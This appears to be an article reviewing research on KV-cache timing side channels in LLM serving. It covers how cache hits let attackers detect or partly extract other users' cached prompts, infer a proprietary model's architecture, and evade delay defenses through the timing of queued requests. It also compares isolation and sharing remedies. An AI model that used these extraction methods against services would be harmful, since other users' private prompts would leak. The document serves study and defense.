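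Caching one more token saves very little time. *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (Song, Pang and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a model with 7 billion parameters takes about 0.045 milliseconds to process one more token on a data-center processor. Client-side times for the similar-sized Llama model at Fireworks varied by about 0.4 seconds, thousands of times as much.

Such noise is harder to average out than usual because sending a guess also stores it, so a fast reply the second time may only reflect the attacker's own first request. Repeated measurements can be valid only if the victim sends the prompt again between them. OpenAI's 1,024-token minimum and 128-token steps are another obstacle. According to the senior project version of the audit, such rules make extraction "all but impossible".

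On their own server, Song and colleagues recovered system prompts, the hidden instructions a developer gives a model. They reported an average accuracy of 92.3%, with 234 queries per token. Gu and colleagues replied that this attack ran locally without network delays, relied on knowing what kind of prompts to expect, explicitly cleared the cache between measurements, and needed over 200 measurements per token. They considered it unlikely to be a real-world threat at the time.

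A later version of Song and colleagues' paper addresses part of this criticism. In it, the attacker no longer uses the server's own command to clear the cache, and needs about 111 queries per recovered token. But the attack still runs over a local network, and the attacker still trains their software on a large collection of prompts similar to the victim's.

The attack also recovered only the beginnings of prompts. Of 200 targets, the 100 most successful attempts recovered an average of 11.6 tokens, and the longest recovered 81. The reported success rate was 89%. If each token independently had that chance of being correct, the chance of getting 20 in a row would be about 10%. Song and colleagues attribute the short recoveries more to their software's guesses than to the timing, so better prediction might recover more of each prompt. They call the privacy risks "completely realistic", but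 they tested commercial services only for signs of caching and carried out the extraction in their own laboratory.

Gu and colleagues suggest that prompts built from a known template, such as a form in which users enter personal information, may be easier targets. *Governing the KV Cache* (Addagada, 2026) shows how much a template narrows the search. vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models, stores prompts in blocks of 16 tokens by default. An unknown block has about 10^83 possible contents, but if the attacker knows everything except an eight-digit account number, there are only 10^8. Checking whether one particular account number is in the cache takes a single guess.

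These figures are numbers of guesses, and they hold only if the attacker reads every reply correctly, which Gu and colleagues found difficult. A hundred million guesses is far too many to try before a typical cache entry expires, but an attacker could try a short list of candidates. Addagada cites InputSnatch, an earlier attack on structured medical prompts, which recovered diseases with 62% success but symptom descriptions with only 13.5%.

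In the Stanford audit, Gu and colleagues showed only that an attacker who already knows a prefix can detect whether it is cached, and they reported that they could not extract prompts. In the background to *CacheProbe*, Fahey wrongly credits them with demonstrating, across major providers, that an attacker can reconstruct cached prompts token by token through binary search. Binary search is also the wrong term, because it rules out half of the possibilities at each step, whereas each request here tests one exact continuation. Fahey's own measurements used known prefixes, so the mistake does not affect them, but they do not support the warning that OpenRouter customers could reconstruct each other's prompts.

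### The timing signal on a busy server

Other customers' requests make response times more erratic, which can hide a cache hit. *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels* (Abu Bakar, 2026) measured this on a shared server running an 8-billion-parameter model. With only the server's ordinary traffic, a randomly chosen hit was faster than a randomly chosen miss about 65% of the time. When extra requests overlapped with about 61% of the measurement time, the figure fell to 53%, barely better than the 50% expected by chance. It rose to 57% when the overlap was almost constant, perhaps because steady traffic disturbs the comparison less than intermittent traffic.

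The cache still worked throughout, but the time it saved was harder to distinguish from other delays. The signal weakened similarly when the model ran across two machines. Tests with SGLang, another program for running models, were inconclusive. Abu Bakar concludes that measurements on a quiet system can overestimate how reliable an attack would be in practice, but does not claim that heavy traffic is a defense.

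Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Where the Savings Go*, give a good reason not to rely on it. When a hit saves the server time, the requests waiting behind it also finish sooner, so an attacker can look at how quickly their other requests finish instead of timing the reply to the guess. Sun and Xiao tested this on one vLLM server while replaying recorded traffic at up to half its capacity. With a single test, they could detect almost perfectly whether a known text of 256 tokens or more was in the cache, and the rate of correct detections exceeded the rate of false ones by at least 0.98.

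This method detects much shorter texts than the audit's simpler timing could reliably detect. It works only if other customers' requests don't arrive at the wrong moment, and results were weaker when a service spread requests over several servers. The attacker must also know the text. Sun and Xiao point out that an attacker who can detect a known text cannot necessarily extract an unknown one, because extraction would require the victim's prompt to stay in the cache through many tests.

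### What caching revealed about an OpenAI model

Caching can reveal how a model works even if every customer has a separate cache, because customers can time their own prompts. Gu and colleagues used such timings to study text-embedding-3-small, the OpenAI embedding model in the audit. OpenAI had not said whether the model was an encoder or a decoder-only model.

Their argument has three parts:

1. The model answered faster when a new prompt had the same beginning as an earlier one but a different ending, so it was reusing work on the beginning.
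2. The embedding changed when the ending changed. The service was therefore not just returning a stored answer to a similar prompt.
3. An encoder could not have reused that work, because a new ending changes its calculations for every earlier token.

If the model is a Transformer, it must then be decoder-only. The researchers state this assumption, and the conclusion depends on it because a recurrent network, which reads text in order and keeps a running summary, could also reuse its work on a shared beginning. The assumption is reasonable, since nearly all current language models are Transformers. The inference adds little for chat models, virtually all of which are known to be decoder-only, but for a proprietary embedding model it may reveal a trade secret.

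The researchers also noticed that fast replies contained slightly different numbers from slow ones. They published three examples in which the same user sent one prompt 25 times. In the first, six replies took less than 0.04 seconds, while the others took between 0.076 and 0.28 seconds. All six fast replies began with the same five numbers, which differed slightly from those in most of the slower replies. Across prompts, the differences were around 10^-4 to 10^-5 in each coordinate.

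Gu and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have stored the keys and values at lower numerical precision than it used when computing them. Some other replies, especially unusually slow ones, differed from both versions, possibly because different types of processor had handled them. The researchers could not inspect OpenAI's system to check either explanation.

The first fast reply in that example came only on the tenth request, which helps explain why the audit needed 25 victim requests to detect caching in this model.

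### Which remedies stop which leaks

Gu and colleagues discuss four main remedies. They protect different things:

| Remedy | Other users' prompts | Model architecture | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate cache for each user | Protected | Exposed | Users can't reuse each other's work |
| A published sharing policy | Exposed, but customers can take precautions | Exposed | Almost none |
| Delaying replies to cache hits | Partly protected | Partly protected | Customers lose the speedup |
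| No prompt caching | Protected | Protected | All savings disappear |

In the senior project, Gu and colleagues recommended ending cache sharing between organizations but considered sharing within an organization reasonable if users knew about it. But in the later paper, they argue that only per-user caching completely prevents prompts from leaking. They still recommend that providers publish their caching policies so that a company can, for example, create separate organizations for employees who should not see each other's data.

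The senior project also suggested withholding server-side times. The audit's results imply this would help only slightly. For GPT-4o mini, average precision would fall from 0.86 to 0.79, but for the other three models with both kinds of timing, average precision differed by no more than 0.02 between the two.

Delaying cache hits until they look like misses would remove the benefit for customers, though the provider would still save processing time. Sun and Xiao show that delaying one reply also doesn't hide the time that the hit saves for later requests. They prove more generally that if customers get faster service because of text other people sent, the extra speed is evidence about that text, so only the provider can keep the savings if nothing is to leak. They therefore recommend a separate cache for each group of people who trust one another. A business that serves many customers through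 one account would have to tell the provider which customers belong to which group.

### The cost of separate caches

Gu and colleagues expected separate caches to keep many of the performance benefits, because different users are unlikely to send prompts that start with the same long text. They did not measure this, and later work gives mixed support.

In *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2025) compared how much cached work could be reused within and between users in three datasets. In one set of multi-turn chats, the reuse rate was 31.5% within users and 9.5% between them, which fits the Stanford team's expectation. ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, had the opposite pattern, with 7.1% within users and 25.5% between them. In a set of prompts for various tasks, all the reuse was between users, at a rate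 of 63.1%.

Giving each user a separate cache increased the time to first token by 2.3% to 8.9% on a 13-billion-parameter model, and by 8.3% to 38.9% on a 70-billion-parameter one. Yan and Zhang (2026) report larger increases in *Mirage*, where isolation raised the median time by about 45% on a 14-billion-parameter model under moderate load, and several-fold on smaller models as the load increased. Both teams were proposing alternatives to isolation, so they had reason to study workloads in which sharing a cache helps.

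The cost to a commercial provider could be lower. Much of the overlap between people's prompts comes from applications that give every user the same instructions, and these prompts usually reach the provider through the developer's single account. A separate cache for each account would preserve that reuse. The savings would disappear only if the developer also separated the application's users, which would be necessary to protect them from one another.

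The proposed alternatives are designed to keep some sharing. SafeKV, a system developed by Chu and colleagues, automatically classifies parts of prompts and shares only those that appear to contain nothing private. It processed up to 2.66 times as much work as the isolation methods they compared it with. On average, it prevented reliable detection in more than 94% of attack tests, so some sensitive text could still leak.

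Mirage shares the cache normally but starts delaying replies when requests follow a sensitive prefix with many different continuations. This is meant to stop attackers from recovering unknown prompts, which takes many guesses. It does not hide the results of the first few guesses, so an attacker who already has the right text might still confirm it. Mirage also lets the processor keep handling other requests at full speed, so the time saved by a hit could still show up in later replies, as in Sun and Xiao's attack.

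Addagada proposes sharing only the common instructions at the start of a prompt and separating everything after them. For a prompt with 2,000 shared tokens followed by 119 private ones, this would keep an estimated 93% of the time saved by full sharing. With 1,500 shared tokens, the figure falls to 63%. Addagada calculated these estimates from response times measured on a real server but did not build and test the scheme. The scheme would require someone to decide where the private part of each prompt begins, and anything private before that point would remain exposed.
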